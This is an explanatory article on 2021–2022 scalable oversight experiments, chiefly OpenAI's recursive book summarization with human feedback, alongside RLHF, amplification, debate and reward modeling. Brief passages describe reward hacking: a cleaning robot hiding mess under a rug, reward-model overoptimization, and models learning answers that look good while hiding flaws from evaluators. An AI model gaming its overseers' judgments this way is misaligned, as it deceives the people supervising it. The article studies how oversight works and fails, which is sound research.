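# Scalable oversight experiments on GPT-3-era language models, 2021–2022

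## The problem of judging what you cannot easily check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks that are too long or too specialized for people to judge unaided. Developers train many AI systems on human judgments because no formula can determine whether a summary is fair or a piece of medical advice is sound. They pay people, usually called labelers, to say which outputs are good, and train the system to produce similar ones. If the labelers cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, the system learns their mistakes. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of the first tests of possible remedies on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text. OpenAI had models summarize whole books and write critiques of summaries, and Anthropic had non-experts answer hard questions with help from an unreliable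 chat assistant.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes how a designer may know the right objective, or know whom to ask about it, but find it impractical to check often. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. The designer instead uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug satisfies that signal but fails the real objective.

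Later authors broadened the definition. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which reports Anthropic's experiment, describes supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More time and money would solve the cleaning robot's problem, but they could not provide a judge who knows more than any living expert. The broader meaning is now common enough that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits it to the 2016 paper. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 mostly concern the older problem. A patient or expert reader could have judged nearly all of the outputs, and the researchers wanted to know how well people could do without the patience or the expertise.

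A judge has to read a novel to find out whether a summary of it omits the turning point of the plot. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that data from labelers who read entire books would cost over 50 times as much per item as data from the method they used instead. They also mention a harder case, a summary of a sub-field of science, where the judge would need expertise as well as time. Counting how many words relate to the topic, or checking each sentence for accuracy, would not reliably catch a summary that misses the point.

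### How models learned from human judgments

The experiments built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), from OpenAI, applied RLHF to summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words). The task suited RLHF because a labeler can check a summary by reading the post.

The team started with a model pretrained to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then trained it to reproduce demonstrations, which were summaries written by the posters themselves. Training a model to imitate outputs written by people is called behavioral cloning. Its training objective does not separate serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as an unexpected synonym. The model also learns to imitate careless demonstrations along with careful ones.

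Next came comparisons. Labelers saw a post with two summaries, which came from various models or from the original poster, and picked the better one. The team released 64,832 of these choices. It used them to train a reward model, which started as a copy of the summarizer and which outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The gap between two scores serves as a prediction of what labelers will choose:

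Probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₀ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores predict that labelers will split evenly between two summaries, and a one-point lead predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the labelers. The summarizer writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the summarizer so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

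R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

Here p is the probability the summarizer now gives to the summary, p₀ is the probability the behaviorally cloned model gave to it, and β is the weight of the penalty. A summary that has become ten times as likely as it was under the cloned model loses about 2.3β in reward. The penalty discourages the model from settling on one kind of output and keeps its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

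This worked well on Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Some of the gain came from RLHF making the summaries longer, but after a correction for length, labelers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

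All of this depends on the labelers' choices. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues describe, labelers liked summaries that copied passages from the source, and the models ended up writing summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor. For the Reddit project, the team therefore supervised labelers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). But this kind of supervision works only on tasks that the researchers can judge themselves, because otherwise they can't correct the labelers.

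The reward model can also be wrong when the labelers judge well. The team trained a series of summarizers against an early reward model, using drift penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The researchers could detect this only because the labelers still recognized a bad summary. If the labelers had made the same errors as the reward model, the scores and the ratings would have risen together while the summaries got worse. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn of this outcome. They write that a model trained on careless judgments may learn to give answers that look good but contain systematic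 flaws that human biases let through.

### Three proposals from 2018

Stiennon and colleagues named tasks that people cannot easily evaluate as a priority for further work, and suggested training models to help with the evaluation. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published three versions of this idea two years earlier, in 2018.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. Suppose a person has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document but cannot take in all of it. The person breaks the question into subquestions about parts of the document, gives each to a copy of a model, and combines the answers. The model then trains to reproduce the combined answer. At the start the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person could have answered alone. Once it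 can answer those questions, the person uses it to answer slightly harder ones, the model learns these too, and the cycle repeats. Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the whole.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. They acknowledged that these results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

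In recursive reward modeling, the helpers assist with judging instead of answering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes starting with a system that people can train unaided through a reward model, then training a series of systems, each helping people judge the outputs of the next, more capable one. In the paper's example, a system writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, and the person judges the draft from their reports. The proposal is in effect amplification with a reward model in place of imitation.

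Leike and colleagues raised two difficulties with their own proposal. First, the reports have to cover everything that matters, because the system being trained may push any neglected aspect of the novel in an arbitrary direction. Second, they did not know whether small errors in one generation of assistants would grow into larger ones in the next.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two copies of a system each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on vacation, one side might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to consider everything about every destination, because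 each side has a reason to raise the point that hurts its opponent most.

In a first test, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language but postponed them because dialog models were still far from human performance.

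### The assumption behind them

The three proposals all assume that judging the assistance is easier than judging the base task, which is the task being supervised. Saunders and colleagues state this assumption outright and give the example of software, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than searching the code for bugs.

RLHF rests on a related premise, that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where anyone who can recognize the right answer could have given it, but they think it holds again once the judge asks for an explanation. The 2018 proposals need a similar advantage when the judge evaluates a summary, a critique or an argument. Debate requires that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may vary from one setting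 to another. The advantage in judging could fail if a false critique is persuasive, a correct refutation is too technical for the judge to follow, or a summary leaves out the one detail that would have changed the verdict.

Part of the case for the assumption is an analogy with proof systems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Irving and colleagues introduced the analogy, and Saunders and colleagues extended it to critiques. It treats the person as a computer limited to a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, and the model as a prover with unlimited computing power. Under behavioral cloning, the person must produce the solutions, so training reaches only problems the person can solve, the class called P. Under RLHF, the person only checks solutions, so training reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. For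 example, a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can be very hard to find but is easy to check. If a second model supplies critiques, the person only has to recognize a valid one, and training can aim for answers that have no valid critique, which is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Critiques of critiques add another level. A debate whose length can grow with the size of the question reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

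Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies and that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Human judges also tire and make mistakes, which the idealized judge does not. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original scheme also assumes an honest debater able to run an exponential number of computational steps, and they designed protocols that need only a polynomial number. The analogy makes the proposals look worth trying, but it does not show how well a paid labeler will do with a page of model-written critiques.

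### What GPT-3 changed

Finding that out required models whose help a person could read and use. Christiano and colleagues had expected that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, and two years later OpenAI had one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes models in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and calls the largest GPT-3. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a handful of examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not do, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). It could also write short news articles that people had difficulty distinguishing from those written by humans.

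A model like GPT-3 could write a summary or a critique in ordinary prose, and with further training it could both do the base task and assist the judge of its work. Its weaknesses were also useful to researchers. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension, so a judge would have real errors to catch. It could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words. A 100,000-word novel is more than sixty times that length, so researchers had a practical reason as well as a theoretical one to split up long texts.

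GPT-3-era models did not know more than their judges across the board, which was the situation that worried people most. Bowman and colleagues observe that with the models of the time, oversight techniques were often both unnecessary and cumbersome. Researchers had to make judging difficult themselves, by limiting judges' time or by choosing tasks whose answers the researchers knew but the judges could not easily check, an approach called sandwiching.

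## Summarizing whole books: how the task was split and the model trained

In September 2021 OpenAI published a way to train a model to summarize books without asking labelers to read whole novels. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarize short passages, then batches of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. During training, labelers never had to judge a summary of more than a few pages of text. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), describes the project as the first large-scale experiment on extending alignment techniques to tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

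### The tree of summaries

The paper starts from a general procedure in which a model can either decompose a task, by asking for the answer to a simpler one, or respond to it, using any answers it has collected. For example, a model writing a report on climate change interventions might ask for a list of the most promising ones. Answering that might require finding out how much good reducing food waste would do. The model makes one request at a time, so a later request can depend on an earlier answer.

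For books, the team trained a model only to write the summaries, and a short program split the text. If a text was short enough to summarize directly, the program left it whole. Otherwise it cut the text into pieces of similar length and applied the same procedure to each piece.

The pieces and their summaries form a tree. The leaf tasks are at the bottom, and in these the model summarizes a passage of the book itself. In every task above them, the model's input consists entirely of summaries. A task's height is the number of steps down to its furthest leaf, so a leaf has height 0 and a task that combines leaf summaries has height 1. A task's depth is the number of steps down from the root, which has depth 0 and produces the summary of the whole book.

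A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense to a reader who has not met the characters. The program therefore placed earlier summaries from the same depth, which the paper calls the previous context, in front of each text. It included as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token window, dropping the oldest first. The team also tried adding earlier text from the book, but the results were worse because the window was too small for the model to use it.

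In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short enough for a leaf:
        input = text
    else:
        chunks = split text into parts of similar length
        summaries = summarize(chunk, depth + 1) for each chunk, in order
        input = summaries joined together
    context = the latest summaries already written at this depth
    summary = model(context, input)
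    add summary to the record for this depth
    return summary
```

Calling summarize(book, 0) runs the whole tree. The program works through the book in order, so when the model reaches a passage, it has already summarized everything before that passage.

### One novel, step by step

The training books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. The team chose narrative fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A typical book produced about 200 leaves and a tree of height 3. The table shows the figures for one such novel. The paper gives the length limits and the approximate numbers of tasks at heights 0 and 1, and the other figures are calculated from these.

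| Height | Tasks | Input to each task | Limit on each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the novel | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10–13 leaf summaries, at most 1,664 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 3 | up to 8 summaries, at most 1,536 tokens | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries, at most 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

The model writes about 224 summaries for this novel, nearly 90% of them at the leaves. The team aimed to shrink the text by a factor of 5 to 10 at each step, though the factor is usually lower at the root, where there may be only two or three summaries to combine. Most summaries were shorter than the limits.

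Dynamically Typed's newsletter item *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the figures for a real but shorter tree from OpenAI's demonstration page. The 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, then a final summary of 116 words. The three steps shortened the text by factors of about 4.4, 8.4 and 6.

A longer book needs only a slightly taller tree. When every task is full, a tree of height 3 holds 13 × 8 × 8 = 832 leaves, or about 500,000 tokens, and another level would multiply that by eight. The method therefore has no fixed length limit, and checking any one summary takes about as long for a very long book as for a short one.

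The previous context does not reach back nearly as far. A 600-token leaf passage and a 128-token summary leave about 1,300 tokens free, enough for ten full-length earlier summaries, which cover roughly the preceding 4,500 words of the novel. If a character left the story 50 pages ago, the model may have no record of who she is when she returns. A full input at height 1 leaves room for only one to three earlier summaries, although each covers more of the book.

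### How labelers trained the model

Training followed the sequence that Stiennon and colleagues had used on Reddit posts. Above the leaves, however, labelers worked from lower-level summaries, which had to be written first. Paying people to write them all would have cost too much, so the best available model wrote them.

Once the model had filled in the lower part of a tree, the team picked a task from it and sent the task's input to a labeler. The labeler either wrote a summary or chose the better of two summaries the current model had written.

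Labelers judged summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also considered whether a summary described larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. The instructions required them to take length into account, so that the model could not get a better rating simply by writing more. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, the labeler had to decide which made better use of its length.

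Labelers working on leaf tasks took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 to write a summary, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. They usually compared every pair among three summaries of the same passage, which spread the reading time over three comparisons. In practice, each comparison then took about 1.8 minutes, while a demonstration took 6.5.

A single model learned the tasks at every height. The tasks all have the same form, some previous context followed by a text to shorten. In early trials, separate models for heights 0 and 1 had worked less well.

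For reinforcement learning, the team kept the penalty for drifting from the behaviorally cloned model, usually with a weight β of 0.02. They started each run from the latest cloned model, even when an earlier reinforcement learning run had produced a better summarizer, because reinforcement learning tended to make the model's writing less varied. At one point, the model had a strong tendency to begin summaries by stating that someone "reflects".

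Labelers judged one task at a time, and the model was rewarded for each task separately. In reinforcement learning, an episode is a sequence of actions that the algorithm treats as a unit when it assigns credit for rewards. Wu and colleagues made every task in the tree its own episode and passed no reward from one to another. Suppose a leaf summary leaves out a letter that turns out, 40 pages later, to explain the plot. The summary may still score well because the letter looked trivial in its own passage. The summary of the whole book will suffer, but its low score will not train the model to keep such letters in leaf summaries.

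### From the first leaves to the full tree

Bad summaries at the bottom of the tree would have wasted the labelers' time higher up, so the team started training at the bottom. In the early rounds they used only the first leaves, the 10 to 13 passages at the start of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task that combines them. The paper calls the resulting tree, which has height 1, the first subtree. They later moved on to tasks from the full tree. They made these changes ad hoc, whenever they thought the model was good enough at the earlier tasks.

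The first subtree covers about 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, or roughly 5% to 6% of the novel in the table, so for much of the project labelers saw only the openings of books. This also avoided having to run the rest of each tree. By the end of that phase, the model could already summarize whole books, although it had trained on only one level above the leaves.

In the full-tree phase, the team chose a depth at random and then a task at that depth, which heavily favored tasks near the top of the tree. The root is one of 224 tasks in the example, but this method would select it a quarter of the time. During reinforcement learning, only about a third of the tasks were leaves. Wu and colleagues later listed this imbalance as one possible reason why full-tree training brought no improvement. They also thought they should have started with shorter passages, since reward modeling worked less well on their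 leaves than it had on Reddit posts.

The model's outputs became its inputs, which caused another difficulty. Above the leaves, the model trained on summaries written by earlier models. Another round of training changed how it wrote, so when it summarized a book, the higher tasks received text unlike the text it had learned from. A model with the "reflects" habit, for example, might send a dozen summaries up the tree that all began the same way. The mismatch was worse later in the book and especially higher in the tree, where more of the input depended on the model's own earlier work.

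The paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift, a term from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which is mainly about incentives. For example, a recommendation system scored on predicting users' clicks could improve its score by predicting better, as its designers want, or by changing the users. The book summarizer had no comparable incentive across tasks, because a summary earned no extra reward for making a later task easier. Its inputs shifted as a side effect of training. A system that passed rewards between levels might have such an incentive.

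Wu and colleagues did not measure the shift systematically, but they generally found that more training on the leaves improved the ratings of summaries at height 1. They left open whether longer episodes would help. Longer episodes would train the model on more of its own output, but the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score text less like its training data.

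### Judging a summary against other summaries

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. For a leaf task, this was a passage of the book. For every other task, it was a set of summaries, even though the goal was to summarize the part of the book those summaries covered.

This rule saved labelers a lot of work. At the root of the example tree, a labeler has to read at most 1,152 tokens, or about 850 words. Labelers who read entire books for the final evaluation took over 12 hours on average to read each one, plus more than an hour to write a summary. The paper estimates that labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 different books in the time needed for 100,000 labels on single tasks.

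In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage given to the model did not, and the model wrote that it was a marriage proposal. A labeler with only that passage could easily have accepted the error. At height 1, the next labeler would then find a marriage proposal in the input. If one candidate summary mentioned the proposal and another mentioned a dance, the rule would favor the one with the proposal, which matches the input but misdescribes the novel.

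Omissions are even harder to notice. When a leaf summary drops a clue, the input at height 1 has no trace of it, so a summary without it can still get full marks for coverage. Small losses also add up. If each of the four steps in a tree of height 3 kept 90% of the important points it received, every summary would look good to the labeler who judged it, but the final one would contain only about 66% of the book's important points. The real loss rate is unknown, but whole-book summaries were rated well below the summaries from any single step.

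Poor summaries low in the tree also made the labels above them less reliable. Labelers rated how coherent their input texts were, and they agreed with each other less often when the input was less coherent. More labels at the top would have helped little if the labelers there were working from incoherent summaries.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against all the book text it covers. Labelers would have used the lower-level summaries as a guide, and could have consulted the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. The score at the root would then have reflected the quality of the book summary itself. The team decided against this because the models could take in so little text and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

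A reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it down through the tree to the passage it came from. This would expose the false marriage proposal, at least to a reader who then read the rest of the chapter. Tracing claims is less useful for finding omissions, because a missing clue leaves no claim to trace.

### How the design compares with the 2018 proposals

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. Like amplification, it builds the answer to a large task from answers to smaller ones. But amplification uses the tree of smaller tasks only for training, and the finished model answers the original question in one step, whereas the book summarizer needed its tree for every book. Training a model to summarize a book in one step would have required a far larger context window, and it would not have saved much computing,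 since the leaves of the tree used most of it.

The two methods also differ in how much of the source the overseer can check. In the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the program that split up the questions could look up facts in the original problem at any level, and it always received correct answers. To find the distance between two points in a network, it got the next point along the path from the model and checked whether the network contained that connection. If not, it reported that it had no answer. Accuracy still fell slightly with each added level, because a correct answer depended on several others. The book summarizer had no such checks above its leaves, so a false statement could reach the final summary.

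Recursive reward modeling better describes what the labelers did, since lower-level summaries helped them judge higher-level ones. In the fantasy-novel example from Leike and colleagues, though, the assistance is separate from the novel being judged, so the person could in principle check the plot summary against the novel. In the book project, the lower-level summaries were both the labeler's assistance and the text being summarized, so an error in them affected the model's summary and the labeler's judgment of it in the same way.

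Leike and colleagues suggested that one model propose a way to divide the evaluation while another looks for important aspects the division leaves out. The book program covered every page, but it could still miss something important about a story. For example, resentment between two characters may build up through small details in many chapters, each too minor to appear in the summary of its passage, even though together they form one of the book's main themes.

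In this project, a program divided the task, and no model learned to do so. The program split books by length, preferring to cut at line breaks, without regard to the story. The project used human labelers and ordinary prose, which the toy experiments lacked, but like them it gave little evidence on whether people or models can find good ways to divide an unfamiliar task. A model that could choose its own subtasks might have included one to find what earlier chapters said about a returning character, or to check whether the request for the heroine's hand was really a proposal. The general procedure allows for such subtasks, but Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to choose them on hard real-world tasks.

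## Summarizing whole books: what the summaries showed

To evaluate the summaries, Wu and colleagues paid people to read whole books, which their method was designed to avoid during training. They chose the 40 books published in 2020 that were most popular on the book website Goodreads and assigned two labelers to each. The books were too new to be in GPT-3's training data, so the models could not have learned the plots from it. Each labeler read the book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's from 1 to 7. At an average of 12 hours per book, the reading alone would have taken about 960 hours.

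The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. Labelers and researchers had agreed about as often on summaries of Reddit posts, so people who have read a novel can apparently judge summaries of it fairly consistently.

### What readers thought of the summaries

More than 5% of the summaries by the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and more than 15% scored 5. Most of the rest scored 4 or lower, and the model's average was well below the human average. The results also depended partly on chance. The model wrote three summaries of each book, with the text divided into passages at slightly different points, and these small shifts were enough to change the summaries significantly.

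One summary that scored 6 was of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. It covers his injuries, his move to his aunt and uncle's house, the millions a dead passenger's brother gives him, and his visit to the crash site, although it wrongly describes the money as left to him in the passenger's will. A summary of the same book by the behaviorally cloned model, which scored 1, repeats one sentence about the boy's fame until it runs out of space.

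The labelers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. *In an Instant* is narrated by the ghost of Finn, a girl who dies when her family's camper crashes in the snow. Her best friend Mo survives and investigates what happened. Labelers gave a 2 to one of the model's summaries, in which Mo dies in the crash and then, two paragraphs later, watches over a wedding. The model had apparently merged the narrator with her friend.

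A model-written summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* that scored 3 contains a similar error. It opens with the death of the heroine's brother Buzz from a heroin overdose. In the next paragraph, Nana, whose relation to the heroine is never explained, becomes addicted to painkillers and also dies of an overdose. The human-written summary describes only one brother, Nana, and one death. Each sentence may have been a fair reading of its source passage, but the model did not connect the two accounts of the same death at any step.

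Labelers also complained that the model often picked out disjointed details and missed the essence of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events, and the model had trouble with flashbacks, characters' states of mind, and invented worlds whose rules the reader has to know. It did better on nonfiction. The six nonfiction books among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the model's summaries. Six books are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the team's view that novels are especially hard to summarize.

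### Two kinds of missing context

The model mistook an invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, an error it might have avoided if it could have read more text at once.

Details that become important only later are harder to handle. In *Big Summer*, a murder mystery, the heroine agrees early on to promote Leela Thakoon's clothing line, and Leela turns out to be the killer. One of the model's summaries, which scored 5, mentions the job but gives only the name of the fashion company. When Leela appears at the end with a gun, a reader of the summary cannot tell that she is the heroine's employer. To make that connection, the model needed either access to the ending while summarizing the early chapters or a way to search back for Leela after reaching the ending. Seeing more of the earlier chapters would not have shown that her name was worth keeping.

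A test by Wu and colleagues suggests that going back to the book with a question helps. They ran the summarizer with the question attached to every step, asking it to answer the question or else summarize whatever was relevant. They checked 100 of the final outputs and found a correct answer in 29, compared with 10 when the model had written ordinary summaries. Another 8 of the question-guided outputs and 12 of the ordinary summaries supported a partial answer or a correct inference. The model could keep a relevant minor detail in the leaf tasks because it had the question. The sample was small, the researchers did the grading, and the method requires running the whole tree again for every question. The result still suggests that the model could find much of what the ordinary summaries lost.

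Searching with a question does not help when nobody knows what to ask. If resentment between two characters builds up through details too small for any chapter summary, a reader who has only the summaries has no reason to ask about it.

### What the benchmarks added

The team also ran two standard tests. BookSum compares a system's summary with a reference summary, using ROUGE scores, which count overlapping words and phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate similarity of meaning. NarrativeQA consists of questions about books and film scripts. The team gave a separate question-answering model their summaries but not the original text, then used ROUGE-L to measure how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Higher scores are better in every column.

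| System | BookSum, ROUGE-1 | BookSum, BERTScore | NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175B model, trained on first subtree | 43.2 | 0.178 | 21.6 |
| 175B model, trained on full tree | 41.5 | 0.182 | 21.0 |
| 6B model, trained on full tree | 36.8 | 0.125 | 17.0 |
| Best earlier system on each test | 39.5 | 0.060 | 32.0 |

The large models beat earlier systems on BookSum but were far behind the best one on NarrativeQA. OpenAI's announcement first claimed a state-of-the-art result on NarrativeQA too, but OpenAI changed this to "competitive" after learning of earlier work with better results. KDnuggets' repost of the announcement, *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), still has the original wording.

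The BookSum and NarrativeQA results are little evidence of how good the final summaries were, because they leave out the last step of the recursion, in which the model turned several summaries into a single account of the book. The final summaries were much shorter than BookSum's reference summaries, so the team submitted the summaries from one level below the top, joined together. They did the same for NarrativeQA, where these longer texts worked better than the final summary, which scored only 18.5.

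The models may also have been trained on some of the books, since Wu and colleagues could not rule out that BookSum texts were in GPT-3's training data. When they gave the NarrativeQA questions to an ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without summaries, it beat the published results on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it came very close. It could only have used what it learned in pretraining. In another test, they renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, and the summarizer still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort.

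Even using new books did not fully prevent the model from drawing on prior knowledge. *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, one of the 40 books from 2020, is a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. A labeler noticed that the model's summary included characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. Prior knowledge made this summary worse, and scores based on word overlap would be much less likely to reveal the error than someone who had read the book.

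### What the labelers' time bought

In the whole-book ratings, the 175-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than the cloned model of the same size. The gap was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models. The team gave the cloned models an advantage by choosing the sampling settings that gave them the best scores on the test books. But the models trained with reinforcement learning had learned from much more human data, so these ratings could not show which method made better use of the labelers' time.

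A separate experiment on the first leaves answered that question for short passages. The team trained 6-billion-parameter models on different amounts of data and asked labelers to rate the results. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one cloned from 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the reinforcement learning model, trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, clearly outperformed one cloned from 20,000 demonstrations.

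The better model also needed less labeling time, about 1,400 hours against 2,200, because comparisons were more than three times as fast to collect as demonstrations. Labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them, at least once the model writes reasonably well. The experiment did not test whether this also holds higher in the tree, where labelers compare summaries of other summaries.

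The saving from splitting up the books is less certain. The estimate that whole-book labels would cost over 50 times as much is based only on how long labelers took for each kind of task. Wu and colleagues never trained a model on whole-book labels. They thought this would probably have been infeasible with simple methods, partly because the model would have had to learn which parts of a very long text mattered, and left it to others to try.

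The estimate also assumes that each reading of a book produces one label. The team acknowledges that labelers could have written several summaries after reading a book once, although the labelers found it hard to make them distinct. Rating the model's summaries would avoid that problem. A labeler who rated 20 summaries of the same book would have spent 36 minutes of reading on each. That is still a lot of time per label, and a reward model would need to learn from many different books. But a smaller set of ratings from people who had read the books, added to the labels from the tree, could have trained the model on errors that the tree's labels missed. The team collected such ratings only for the final evaluation.

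### How far up the tree the feedback helped

The most important result for scalable oversight was disappointing, because training on the full tree brought no overall improvement over training on only the first subtree, at the opening of each book. The rest of the tree included tasks that combined summaries of summaries, yet readers rated the two models' summaries about equally highly. On the benchmarks, the first-subtree model scored slightly better on two of the three measures in the table.

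More training on the full tree then produced a final 175-billion-parameter model that was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team had learned this from ratings of individual tasks before the whole-book evaluation began, and had committed to using the earlier model for its main results.

The team could not explain the decline. They had tuned the largest models very little because of the cost. The shortage of leaf tasks in training is a less likely explanation, since the last model scored worse at every height. The team suspected the reinforcement learning stage because the cloned model and the reward model had not become significantly worse on the lower tasks, but they could not rule out a bug or an unlucky run.

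One result suggests that the model did learn something from labels higher in the tree. The best full-tree model did better than the best first-subtree model on the higher tasks and worse on the lower ones, and its summaries of whole books were about as good. Better training might have kept the gain without the loss, but nobody tested this.

The results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. A model could apply the recursive procedure to a whole novel and produce a summary with much of the important information. Labelers gave useful feedback on short passages, and they could also give it one level up by relying on summaries the model had written, so the model's output helped people supervise a larger task. The experiment does not show that feedback kept improving the model as this step was repeated.

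The whole-book evaluation also does not isolate the value of the single assisted step, because it included models trained on the first subtree and on the full tree but none trained only on leaves. A leaf-only model would have used human feedback only on summaries of original text, which labelers could check directly. If it had done as well as the others when applied to the higher levels of the tree, the assisted labels would have added nothing. This is a real possibility, because Wu and colleagues had noticed earlier that more training on leaves improved summaries one level up.

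The result also has a more favorable interpretation. If a model learns a skill on tasks people can judge and applies it to tasks they can't, developers may not need labels for the harder tasks. That would be valuable, but it is a different solution to the problem, and it depends on the skill carrying over. The team knew how well the skill had carried over because labelers could read the books. For a task that no one can check, developers would have to assume that it had.

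### Can hard tasks be split up at all?

Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how far natural tasks can be split into parts, and cite an experiment by Ought, a research organization. In *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, Ought (2020) tested, without using machine learning, whether people could judge claims about a text when each saw only a small piece of the argument. According to Owain Evans, one of the researchers, the goal was to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods were viable.

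An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges saw one step at a time. One judge might decide whether some quotations supported a subclaim, while another assumed the subclaims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

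When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the full two-layer arguments, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose afterward how to combine the judges' estimates and how high the result had to be for a step to pass, using the settings that worked best on the same data. Under three other settings, accuracy was between 55% and 67%, and Ought called the method brittle.

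One-layer arguments, which went straight from quotations to the claim, reached 65%. The experiment was too small to show whether the second layer made a real difference. As in the book project, one step of decomposition seemed to help, but it was unclear whether more steps helped further.

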